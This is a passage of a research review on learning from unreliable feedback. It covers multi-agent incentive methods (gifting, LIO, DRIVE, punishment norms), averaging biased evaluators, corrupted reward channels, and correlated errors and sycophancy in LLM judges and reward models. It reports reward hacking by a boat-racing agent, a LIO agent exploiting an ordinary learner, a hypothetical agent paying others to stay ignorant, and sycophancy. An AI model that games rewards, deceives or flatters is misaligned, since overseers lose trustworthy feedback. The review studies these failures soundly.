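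|---|---|---|
| States | Shared by all agents, though each may see only part | The learner's situation |
| Actions | Every agent chooses one | Only the learner chooses one, and scores do not count as actions |
| Transitions | Depend on all agents' actions | Depend only on the learner's action |
| Reward | Each agent receives its own | One latent reward, which the learner never sees |
| Other agents | Players with rewards to maximise | Evaluators with biases but no rewards |
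| Discount factor | Applies to each agent's total reward | Applies to the learner's total reward |
| Usual goal of the analysis | An equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone | The policy with the highest latent reward |

### Evaluators as players

An evaluator that adapts in pursuit of a goal is effectively a player. In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's experiments, some evaluators adjust their bias to regain the learner's trust, and they describe each score as the output of the evaluator's own policy. They nevertheless call an evaluator a "corruptible critic rather than a co-player".

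A Social MDP with such evaluators can become a Markov game with hidden information. The construction has five parts:

1. **Players.** These are the learner and the M evaluators.
2. **Actions.** The learner chooses an action from A. The evaluators see it, and each then chooses a score.
3. **States.** The state of the game contains s, the learner's latest action, the latest scores and a hidden label that determines which latent reward is the true one. Chance picks the label at the start.
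4. **Observations.** The learner sees everything except the label. The evaluators see the label, or at least some evidence about it.
5. **Transitions and rewards.** The situation s changes according to P, whatever the scores are. The learner's reward is R*(s, a), which counts towards its total although it never sees it. Each evaluator has a reward of its own, for example for deliveries to its office.

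The bias bₘ, the difference between the evaluator's average score and R*, now follows from the evaluator's policy instead of being part of the model's definition. Fixing the evaluators' policies turns the game back into a Social MDP, just as fixing the second robot's policy turns the two-robot corridor into an ordinary MDP.

We can use the game to answer questions that the Social MDP cannot answer. Suppose a manager earns a bonus for each delivery to the near office, and the robot treats the button presses as honest feedback. The manager's best policy is to press green for the near office and red for the far one. A robot that knows about the bonus should ignore the buttons, because the manager would press them the same way whichever office was the better choice. In the Social MDP, this manager is an evaluator with a large bias, and the model doesn't predict what the manager would do once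 the robot began ignoring the buttons.

The simpler model, the Social MDP, still has an advantage because it needs only the evaluators' biases. Solving the game requires specifying what every evaluator wants, which nobody knows for thousands of anonymous raters. A biased score misleads the learner in the same way whether it comes from laziness or malice, so knowing the biases is enough for Ghasemi and Crowley's main result, which concerns a majority of evaluators with the same bias.

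The Social MDP also has a standard of success that does not depend on the players, whereas an equilibrium in a game can be stable even if every parcel goes to the wrong office. But Ghasemi and Crowley need a game to describe how adaptive evaluators settle into a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium", because an equilibrium requires evaluators with rewards and the Social MDP tuple contains none.

The name "Social MDP" is also ambiguous. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) had already used it for a different model, in which a robot reasons recursively about other agents' goals and its reward combines physical and social goals. An extended version covers cooperation, conflict, coercion, competition and exchange. That model has no evaluators, and the robot has to work out what other agents want, not whether their feedback is reliable.

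### Gifts between agents

In several MARL methods, agents reward or punish one another, so the evaluators really are players. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple version with ten agents in Harvest, the game in which greedy picking destroys the supply of apples. Each agent had a beam that removed other agents for 25 steps and a second beam that gave away 1 point, split equally among the agents within range. The researchers compared three rules for paying for gifts:

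- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses what it gives.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 points per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** each agent earns 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Under both budget rules, agents picked so greedily between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training that the apples ran out, and the same happened to agents that could not give gifts. Only the agents with zero-sum gifts avoided this, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

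Much of this benefit seems to have been a side effect, rather than a result of agents learning to reward one another for restraint. Agents took random actions during training, so they sometimes gave points away by accident. Removing nearby agents with the other beam prevented these losses. Lupu and Precup think agents therefore learned early in training to aim that beam, and could then use this skill to limit how many agents picked apples.

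There is some evidence that the gifts also worked as intended. When the researchers disabled both beams, agents trained with zero-sum gifts still became greedy more slowly than the others. But every group had almost stopped giving by the end of training, because each agent does best if it accepts gifts and gives none. The agents also looked identical, so a giver could not favour those that had been generous before.

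Gifts may work better when the main obstacle to cooperation is risk. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that agents in a stag hunt often learn to settle for the safe option. When they can give gifts, they do so early in training, which reduces the risk of hunting, and they learn to hunt together.

### Learning what to reward

Treating a gift as an ordinary action is a problem because reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows in the same episode. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* with a method called LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate *incentive function*, which determines how much reward it gives the others for their actions.

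For a giver, agent 1, and a recipient, agent 2, each round of training has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Agent 2 receives its reward from the game plus the incentives from agent 1, which depend on the parameters η₁ of agent 1's incentive function.
2. Agent 2 updates its policy from θ₂ to θ₂′ to increase this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
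4. Agent 1 adjusts η₁ to increase J₁(θ₂′) − αL. Here J₁ is its own reward from the game in the new episode, L is the total it paid in the first episode, and α sets how much paying costs.

The update therefore has two levels. The recipient learns from the incentives, and the giver learns from what the recipient has learned. Leaving out the cost, the direction in which agent 1 changes η₁ is

(∂θ₂′/∂η₁)ᵀ · ∂J₁/∂θ₂′.

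The first factor measures how the incentives changed agent 2's policy, and the second measures how that change affects agent 1's reward. With more agents, each can both give and receive incentives, and a giver sums this product over all recipients.

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA. But a LOLA agent can shape others only through its own moves in the game, while a LIO agent can shape them by giving them rewards, whatever moves it makes. A LIO agent also waits until the recipient has learned, whereas a LOLA agent predicts the other agent's learning step.

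In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on social influence, an agent earns one more point by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. Agent 2 then becomes more likely to cooperate if η_C − η_D > 1. Agent 1 earns 2 points more when agent 2 cooperates, so its updates raise η_C and lower η_D until this condition holds. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate. The proof does not subtract the incentives from the giver's reward, and the matching experiment set α to 0. Even if they were subtracted in full, agent 1 would gain by giving between 1 and 2 points for cooperation that it would not otherwise get.

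The experiments also included Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door. The door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 with two players and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners ended up with negative totals, and agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only in some runs.

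In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise it.

However, the harvester became worse at judging its partner's actions late in training. Regular tests with scripted partners showed that, at several points in training, it rewarded successful cleaning much more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that its real partner had stopped missing, so the harvester forgot how to tell misses from successful cleaning. An evaluator that learns only from a competent partner can lose the ability to recognise mistakes.

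More troubling, a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma learned to defect while rewarding the other for cooperating. Their combined reward from the game was close to −3, which means about 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for the ordinary learner. Mutual defection would have given the ordinary learner −2.

Whether this is exploitation depends on what the payments are worth to the ordinary learner. If they are like money, it would cooperate only for a payment that more than made up for its loss. If they are only a signal it was trained to maximise, the LIO agent made it worse off without losing anything itself. LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents could misuse incentives to exploit others.

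### Recent incentive methods

Later methods address some of LIO's weaknesses. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO agents no longer cooperate reliably when the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are rescaled, even though the best choices stay the same. The size of the incentives LIO learns depends on the size of the original rewards.

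DRIVE replaces learned incentives with an exchange of reward differences. When an agent does at least as well as it predicted, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that reward. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

Suppose a defector earns 0 and the agent it exploits earns −3, which is also that agent's recent average. The reply is −3 − 0 = −3. The exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the other agent with 0, so the defector no longer benefits from defecting. The same would happen if all the payoffs were multiplied by ten.

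The exchange relies on honest reports. If the exploited agent reported an average of −10, the defector would lose 10 points and the exploited agent would end up with 7.

Other work extends what agents can exchange and why:

- In *History Matters* (2026), two agents take turns at needing to help each other. Without payments, both learned to refuse. When they could transfer money, each helped at all ten of its opportunities in an episode.
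- *PIMAEX* (2025) combines incentives between agents with rewards for influence, to encourage exploration.
- *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that earlier gifting methods transfer only a number, not an object that the recipient needs for its task.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) makes the broader criticism that methods based on peer rewards and sanctions typically assume a suitable reward structure already exists. In practice, balancing individual goals against the good of the group is often the difficult part.

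### Learning norms from punishment

With gifts and LIO, each agent judges for itself, whereas the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn what the group disapproves of. Each time one agent is in a position to punish another, a public record shows what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Not punishing counts as approval. This interpretation of silence works only because the record includes every opportunity to punish.

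Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. Agents learn from being punished themselves, which is evaluative learning, and from the punishment of others, which is at least partly observational.

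In one of the two test games, agents could replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red berries, half preferred green and none preferred blue. Everyone would gain if the group settled on one colour, but planting took time that an agent could have spent eating.

In 20 training runs, groups with the classifier settled on a dominant colour more often than groups without it, and their members earned more reward on average, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished. The number of punishments hardly changed, so the benefit must have come from a change in whom agents punished. Results were similar in the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean.

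However, some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue berries early and punished those that did not plant, the classifier learned to approve of blue. The group then kept to a norm that every member liked less than the alternatives.

The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves of it. Alternatively, agents that have started to cooperate may still receive some random punishments, from which the classifier learns that the group disapproves of cooperation.

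Rewarding agents for punishing can fail completely. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained two agents with a bonus for punishing in the game with red and blue coins. Both ended up punishing every action because they optimised only the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, the punisher loses reward instead. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would harm it most, and treats those actions as defection. The agent punishes worse defections more harshly, and punishes less often if earlier punishments did not reduce defection.

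They first tested this in a game where five agents can each put 1 point into a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. An agent therefore earns more by contributing if each of the other four fines non-contributors more than 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost to the punisher tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

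In the coin game, agents using the full method collected a total reward of 24.63, compared with 0.01 without the network that identifies defection. Removing the adjustable probability of punishment lowered the total only to 24.62, so the adjustment was not what made agents cooperate. It may still reduce the reward agents lose by punishing, which the total leaves out.

Identifying the right behaviour to punish mattered much more. These agents punish whatever harms them, which works in games where selfishness hurts everyone. In other situations, an agent might punish a rival for being better at the task.

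### Incentives that mislead

An agent that can reward others can also reward them for the wrong things. *Deception in Social Learning* gives an example from Harvest. An agent with unlimited gifts could reward the others for not exploring, so that they never learned where the apples were, and keep most of the apples for itself.

The scheme benefits the giver immediately if gifts don't reduce the giver's own reward. If the giver loses as many points as the recipient gains, giving an agent 2 points to forgo an apple worth 1 is a net loss, unless the agent keeps avoiding apples after the gifts stop. This example is hypothetical, and the review includes no experiment in which agents learned to deceive in this way. The closest evidence is the LIO agent that defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating.

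The review discusses several possible defences, all of which have weaknesses:

- **Probing.** An agent can put others in tempting situations and classify them by how they behave. This assumes that a cheat stays a cheat, which is doubtful for agents that keep learning. The review also considers it unethical to create temptations just to see who gives in.
- **Conversation.** An agent can try to identify deceivers from what they say over a cheap communication channel. This is less intrusive, but a good deceiver may pass the test.
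- **Inequity aversion.** Agents can punish anyone who gains an unfair advantage. To do this fairly, they have to distinguish deception from skill, and agents that feel guilt about inequality are open to exploitation by agents that do not.
- **Reputation.** Agents can reject incentives from givers with a bad reputation. They must then be able to recognise one another, unlike the agents in Lupu and Precup's experiment, and a patient deceiver could behave well until the others trusted it.

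The review also criticises most of this research for testing groups of similar agents. Methods that work when every agent uses the same algorithm may fail when one agent has different goals.

Ghasemi and Crowley distinguish their work from MARL by saying that MARL often focuses on joint equilibria in a shared physical world, while the main problem in a Social MDP is whether the feedback is reliable. This is a fair description of what researchers emphasise, since the studies of gifts, incentives and sanctions mostly measure success by whether the group cooperates and how much it earns. But *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of MARL from five years earlier, made unreliable feedback its central problem, so concern with unreliable feedback does not separate the two fields.

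A better way to distinguish them is by whether the learner can check other agents' feedback against a separate reward. In Harvest or Cleanup, an agent receives rewards from both the game and other agents. If it keeps the two apart, it can notice that other agents are rewarding it even though it collects few apples. In a Social MDP, all the feedback comes from evaluators, so the learner has no separate reward to check it against.

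### When other agents keep changing

When several agents learn at once, each one faces a changing problem, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. In a game with two agents, the transitions that agent 1 experiences are

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum is over agent 2's actions a₂. The rules of the game, T, stay the same, but P₁ changes whenever agent 2 changes its policy π₂. The same applies to agent 1's average reward. What happens next then depends on more than the present state and action, because it also depends on what the other agent has learned so far. This breaks the Markov property, on which most guarantees for single-agent methods rely.

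Suppose two delivery robots block each other whenever both turn right into a corridor. Turning right earns a robot 3 points if the corridor is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while turning left earns 1. If the second robot turns right on 20% of its trips, turning right earns the first robot 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average, without discounting. If the second robot learns to turn right on 80% of its trips, this average falls to 0.6, and the first robot should turn left. If both robots adapt at the same speed, they may both abandon the corridor, find it empty and return.

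Of the three kinds, observational learning is the least affected by other agents changing as they learn. A log of past trips stays fixed, although it can go out of date. A demonstrator that is still learning may change its behavior while the watcher is copying it, but the watcher can still check what it has copied against its own reward.

In social influence, the learner often tries to change the other agent, but those changes make the learner's knowledge of that agent out of date. For example, an action that earned a large influence reward earns nothing once the others have learned to ignore it. LOLA and LIO partly solve this by accounting for the other agent's learning, but only one step at a time.

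In evaluative learning, the change can affect the goal itself. When the manager's standards drift, P stays constant but the reward does not.

Developers can prevent such changes by freezing the evaluator, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their classifier. This gives the learner a stable target, but any mistakes in the evaluator's judgement become permanent. Methods such as DRIVE are designed to cope with some changes without freezing the evaluator. Altmann and colleagues mention people who adjust their feedback during training as one source of sudden shifts in reward. If those people double the points they give every action, the best action stays the same, and a method that ignores scale can keep learning as before. If they start to prefer a different action, the learner has to work out whether they have learned something or just changed their minds.

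## When most evaluators share the same bias

Suppose ten people in the office score the delivery robot's trips, and the robot learns from their average score. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in the average, but a mistake most of the ten share does not.

### What averaging removes

Since each score in the Social MDP is the latent reward plus bias plus noise, the average score from M evaluators is

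R̄(s, a) = R*(s, a) + (1/M) Σₘ bₘ(s, a) + (1/M) Σₘ ε⁽ᵐ⁾.

If the evaluators' noise terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√M. With σ = 1, averaging over a hundred evaluators reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. But if all hundred have a bias of 1, the average bias is still 1.

The robot learns the wrong action only if the evaluators' average bias favours that action by more than the true difference in reward. If the far office is worth 3 points and the near office 1, the average bias must favour the near office by more than 2 points. Opposite biases cancel, for example if one evaluator works in the near office and another in the far one. A bias that adds the same amount to every action leaves the ranking unchanged.

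Evaluators can also make the same random mistakes, for example because they all misread the same delivery note. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ, the average of n evaluators is only as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.4, ten evaluators are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of evaluators is worth more than 1/0.4 = 2.5.

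### Who flatters whom

Ghasemi and Crowley distinguish truthful evaluators from adversarial and sycophantic ones. Adversarial evaluators include lazy annotators who reward shortcuts, while sycophantic evaluators favour whatever the learner already tends to do.

The last label is confusing because sycophancy in AI usually means that a model flatters its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that the model should have corrected. Ghasemi and Crowley use the word for the reverse, an evaluator that flatters the learner.

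Someone who gives a thumbs-up to every answer they agree with is not a sycophantic evaluator by Ghasemi and Crowley's definition, because their bias depends on their own opinion, not on the learner's policy. Such biases partly cancel when evaluators hold different opinions, but add up when most hold the same mistaken one.

Ghasemi and Crowley's experiments do not follow their definition closely either. In one of them, the "sycophants" report a reward of 10 for a worthless square on a grid, whatever the learner has been doing. This fixed bias is also the simplest case to analyse.

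### Ten evaluators and two options

Suppose the robot has a good option and a bad one, and eight of its ten evaluators have them the wrong way round.

| | Good option | Bad option |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of two honest evaluators | 1 | 0 |
| Score from each of eight biased evaluators | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |

The mean favours the bad option, and so does the median, which is a common defence against extreme scores.

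Now suppose only four evaluators are biased, but they give the bad option a score of 5. The good option's mean is 0.6 and the bad option's is 2, so the mean still favours the bad option. The medians are 1 and 0, so the median favours the good one. A minority cannot make the median favour the bad option here, however extreme its scores, but a single evaluator could make the mean do so by scoring the bad option above 9.

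Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 prevents such exaggeration, but it protects the mean only if honest evaluators use the whole scale. If they score the good option 0.6 and the bad option 0.4, two biased evaluators who score them 0 and 1 will put the bad option ahead, 0.52 to 0.48.

RLHF usually relies on comparisons instead of scores. The reward model typically assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

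1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If eight people in ten prefer the bad answer, the best fit puts its score ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 above the good one's. More comparisons from similar people would make this estimate more precise, but no closer to the truth.

### Why a better learner does worse

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that when feedback favours the wrong action, a learner that scores well on the feedback scores poorly on the latent reward. Let a* be the action with the highest latent reward and a_soc the action with the highest average feedback. Assume they differ, and let Δ = R*(a*) − R*(a_soc) be the latent reward lost each time the learner picks a_soc.

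Their Proposition 1 is that if the learner's regret on the observed feedback grows more slowly than the number of steps T, its latent regret grows in proportion to T:

latent regret ≥ TΔ − O(√(T ln T)).

The last term grows no faster than a constant times √(T ln T). The proof uses UCB1, the algorithm for repeated choices among fixed options:

1. Every time the learner picks an action other than a_soc, it loses some observed feedback. Let δ be the smallest such loss.
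2. UCB1 keeps its observed regret below C√(T ln T) for some constant C. On average, it can therefore pick other actions at most C√(T ln T)/δ times.
3. It picks a_soc on all the remaining steps, which number at least T − C√(T ln T)/δ.
4. Each of those steps costs Δ in latent reward. The other steps cannot make up for this, because no action is better than a*. The latent regret is therefore at least Δ(T − C√(T ln T)/δ).

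When eight of ten evaluators are biased, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If C = 1, the learner picks the good option at most about 506 times in 10,000 steps, so it loses at least 9,494 points. A learner that ignored the feedback and chose at random would lose about 5,000 points.

The √(T ln T) term is specific to UCB1 and algorithms with a similar guarantee. With a slower algorithm, the learner takes longer to settle on a_soc, but its latent regret still eventually grows in proportion to T.

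The proposition assumes that the feedback and the latent reward favour different actions, so it does not show that such a mismatch will occur. Ghasemi and Crowley nevertheless call objective decoupling "a structural inevitability" for standard agents in social settings. To support that claim, they would need evidence that evaluators' biases are usually large enough to change which action looks best.

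Regret that grows in proportion to time is not necessarily large, either. If Δ is 0.001, the learner loses one point every thousand steps.

### Weighting evaluators by reliability

An obvious improvement on a plain average is to give reliable evaluators more weight, but this requires finding out who is reliable without knowing the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that researchers still use:

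1. Assume that the majority's label for each item is right.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates by comparing their labels with the assumed ones.
3. Use these error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item, so that reliable evaluators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This works well when a few evaluators are careless, because they keep disagreeing with everyone else. But if the ten evaluators judge many pairs of options and eight of them nearly always pick the bad one, step 1 treats the bad option as correct. Step 2 then rates those eight as accurate and the two honest evaluators as nearly always wrong.

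If the estimated accuracies are 0.9 for the eight biased evaluators and 0.1 for the two honest ones, each biased vote for the bad option multiplies the odds in its favour by 9. Each honest vote against it does the same, because a vote from someone estimated to be nearly always wrong is treated as evidence for the opposite. Together, the ten votes multiply the odds in favour of the bad option by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

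More data of the same kind cannot correct this, because the labels fit equally well if the eight evaluators are accurate and the two are not, or if the two are accurate, the eight are not, and every true label is flipped. The method has to assume that the evaluators are mostly right. In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, it worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased, began to perform worse at 40% and failed at 60%.

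The limit of one half applies only when the biased evaluators agree with one another. If seven of the ten answered at random, the method could usually find the three honest ones because they would agree with one another.

### Is this a fourth dogma?

Ghasemi and Crowley call the assumption that feedback is the truth "Dogma 4", adding it to the three in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), but their summary of those three does not match the original.

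| Abel and colleagues' dogmas | Ghasemi and Crowley's summary |
|---|---|
| Researchers focus on modelling environments instead of agents | All goals can be expressed as cumulative reward |
| Learning means finding a solution and then stopping | Reward is a function of state and action |
| All goals can be expressed as maximising reward | Reward is a single number |

Only the reward hypothesis appears in both columns. The other two items in the summary resemble points Abel and colleagues raise when they discuss that hypothesis.

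The error does not affect the proof, but the summary omits that Abel and colleagues want researchers to treat learning as continual adaptation. This is relevant because a learner whose evaluators keep changing their minds can never finish learning.

### What a learner cannot find out

Researchers had questioned whether the reward signal was true well before 2026. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the MDP with a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent sees. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

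Their first result is that without assumptions about the corruption, no learner can do well in every case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, but different corruption makes the agent see the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so if it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. So the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

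Dawid and Skene's method has the same symmetry, as does the Social MDP. The Social MDP's bias terms can take any value, so any set of scores is consistent with any latent reward.

Everitt and colleagues next considered easier worlds, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, few states are corrupt, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt are worth 0.5 or more. Even so, they constructed cases in which an agent that maximises the observed reward does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.9 reward per step in the long run.

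An agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise the expected *true* reward can do equally badly. Its reasoning accounts for the fact that some rewards may be false but cannot identify which ones, so it settles on the state that seems best, which in the worst case is corrupt.

The underlying problem is that the agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a false reward. The agent needs evidence about each state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's actions, from stories or from occasional careful evaluations. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can then learn the true reward if one of two conditions holds for every state:

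- The agent can observe the state's reward from at least one place that is certainly free of corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt.

If at most two places are corrupt, five observations are enough, because at least three are correct and therefore agree.

Everitt and colleagues had faulty sensors in mind and suggest that human misjudgements need different assumptions, but the comparison with evaluators is still useful. For evaluators, the second condition is another majority rule, so outvoting eight biased evaluators would take at least nine honest ones. The first condition requires only one trustworthy source, however many of the others are biased. Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy of testing evaluators against checkable facts relies on such a source.

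### Language models make the same mistakes

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often evaluators share a bias. Researchers often combine several AI judges in a panel, hoping the judges will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

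Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for n_eff, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

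The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 70.7%. Panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, so people also share mistakes, but fewer.

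Correlated judges can still be useful. When Kohli had the nine models compare pairs of answers, they were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes, but the majority was right on 93% of pairs. Across Kohli's tests, though, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

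Shared mistakes therefore gave the wrong side a majority on only 28% of the sentence items and 7% of the answer pairs. People also disagreed on some of those sentence items. On the rest, adding more judges of the same kind would probably not have changed the verdict.

### AI judges often favour related models

Shared mistakes also affect which models a judge rates highly, because a judge will accept a wrong answer if the judge would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

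In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers written by other models. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Controlling for people's judgements of quality did not reduce this effect, but controlling for how predictable the judge found each answer reduced it by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed which one the judges picked in 55%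 of cases.

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used those three to judge the small models. Their measure of bias, where 0 means none, ranged from about 0 to 37% across pairs of judges on one benchmark.

Other findings are less clear. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-examined reports that judges prefer their own answers. A judge may pick its own wrong answer only because it cannot tell which answer is right. To test this, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and judges often chose that one too.

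They estimate that this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this and other work and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws. The same problem may inflate estimates of family preference, since related models tend to fail on the same questions.

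A judge's bias towards a model family matters less when training a model than when ranking models. During training, the judge usually compares two answers from the same learner, so any bonus for the family cancels out. A preference for familiar text can still affect the comparison, because a judge related to the learner may give higher scores to answers the learner was already likely to write. This would make it a sycophantic evaluator in Ghasemi and Crowley's sense.

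### Shared tastes in style and flattery

Judges can also share a preference for certain features of an answer, no matter who wrote it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. AI judges preferred the version that flattered the user about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes another bias that AI judges share. Their ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's self-description in a way that human ratings did not. Adding more AI judges to a panel does not remove this bias. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that one did not share the others' bias related to answer length.

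People also share tastes. In a sample of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers used a format such as a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. A list or a longer answer is sometimes better, so these preferences are not always biases. But reward models can exaggerate them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one feature at a time, people on average slightly disliked the answers that exaggerated the feature, while a reward model clearly preferred them.

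Whether people reward flattery matters most for the usual kind of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
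| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreeable answers only slightly, and the user was often right and deserved agreement. The bias also depended on who was judging. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. An AI model rated how agreeable each answer was, so its biases could affect these figures. However, the overall preference for agreeable answers also appeared with two other AI graders.

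*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that annotators who work under the same conditions may become biased in the same direction. Developers may find it hard to notice a shared bias in their own data because a common quality check is to measure how often annotators agree, and annotators with the same bias agree with one another.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of the mismatch that Proposition 1 assumes. It used factual questions whose wording pushed the model towards a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that went along with it scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so a model trained on those scores would learn to agree. On the rest, the reward models did not favour agreement.

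## Testing evaluators against facts that can be checked

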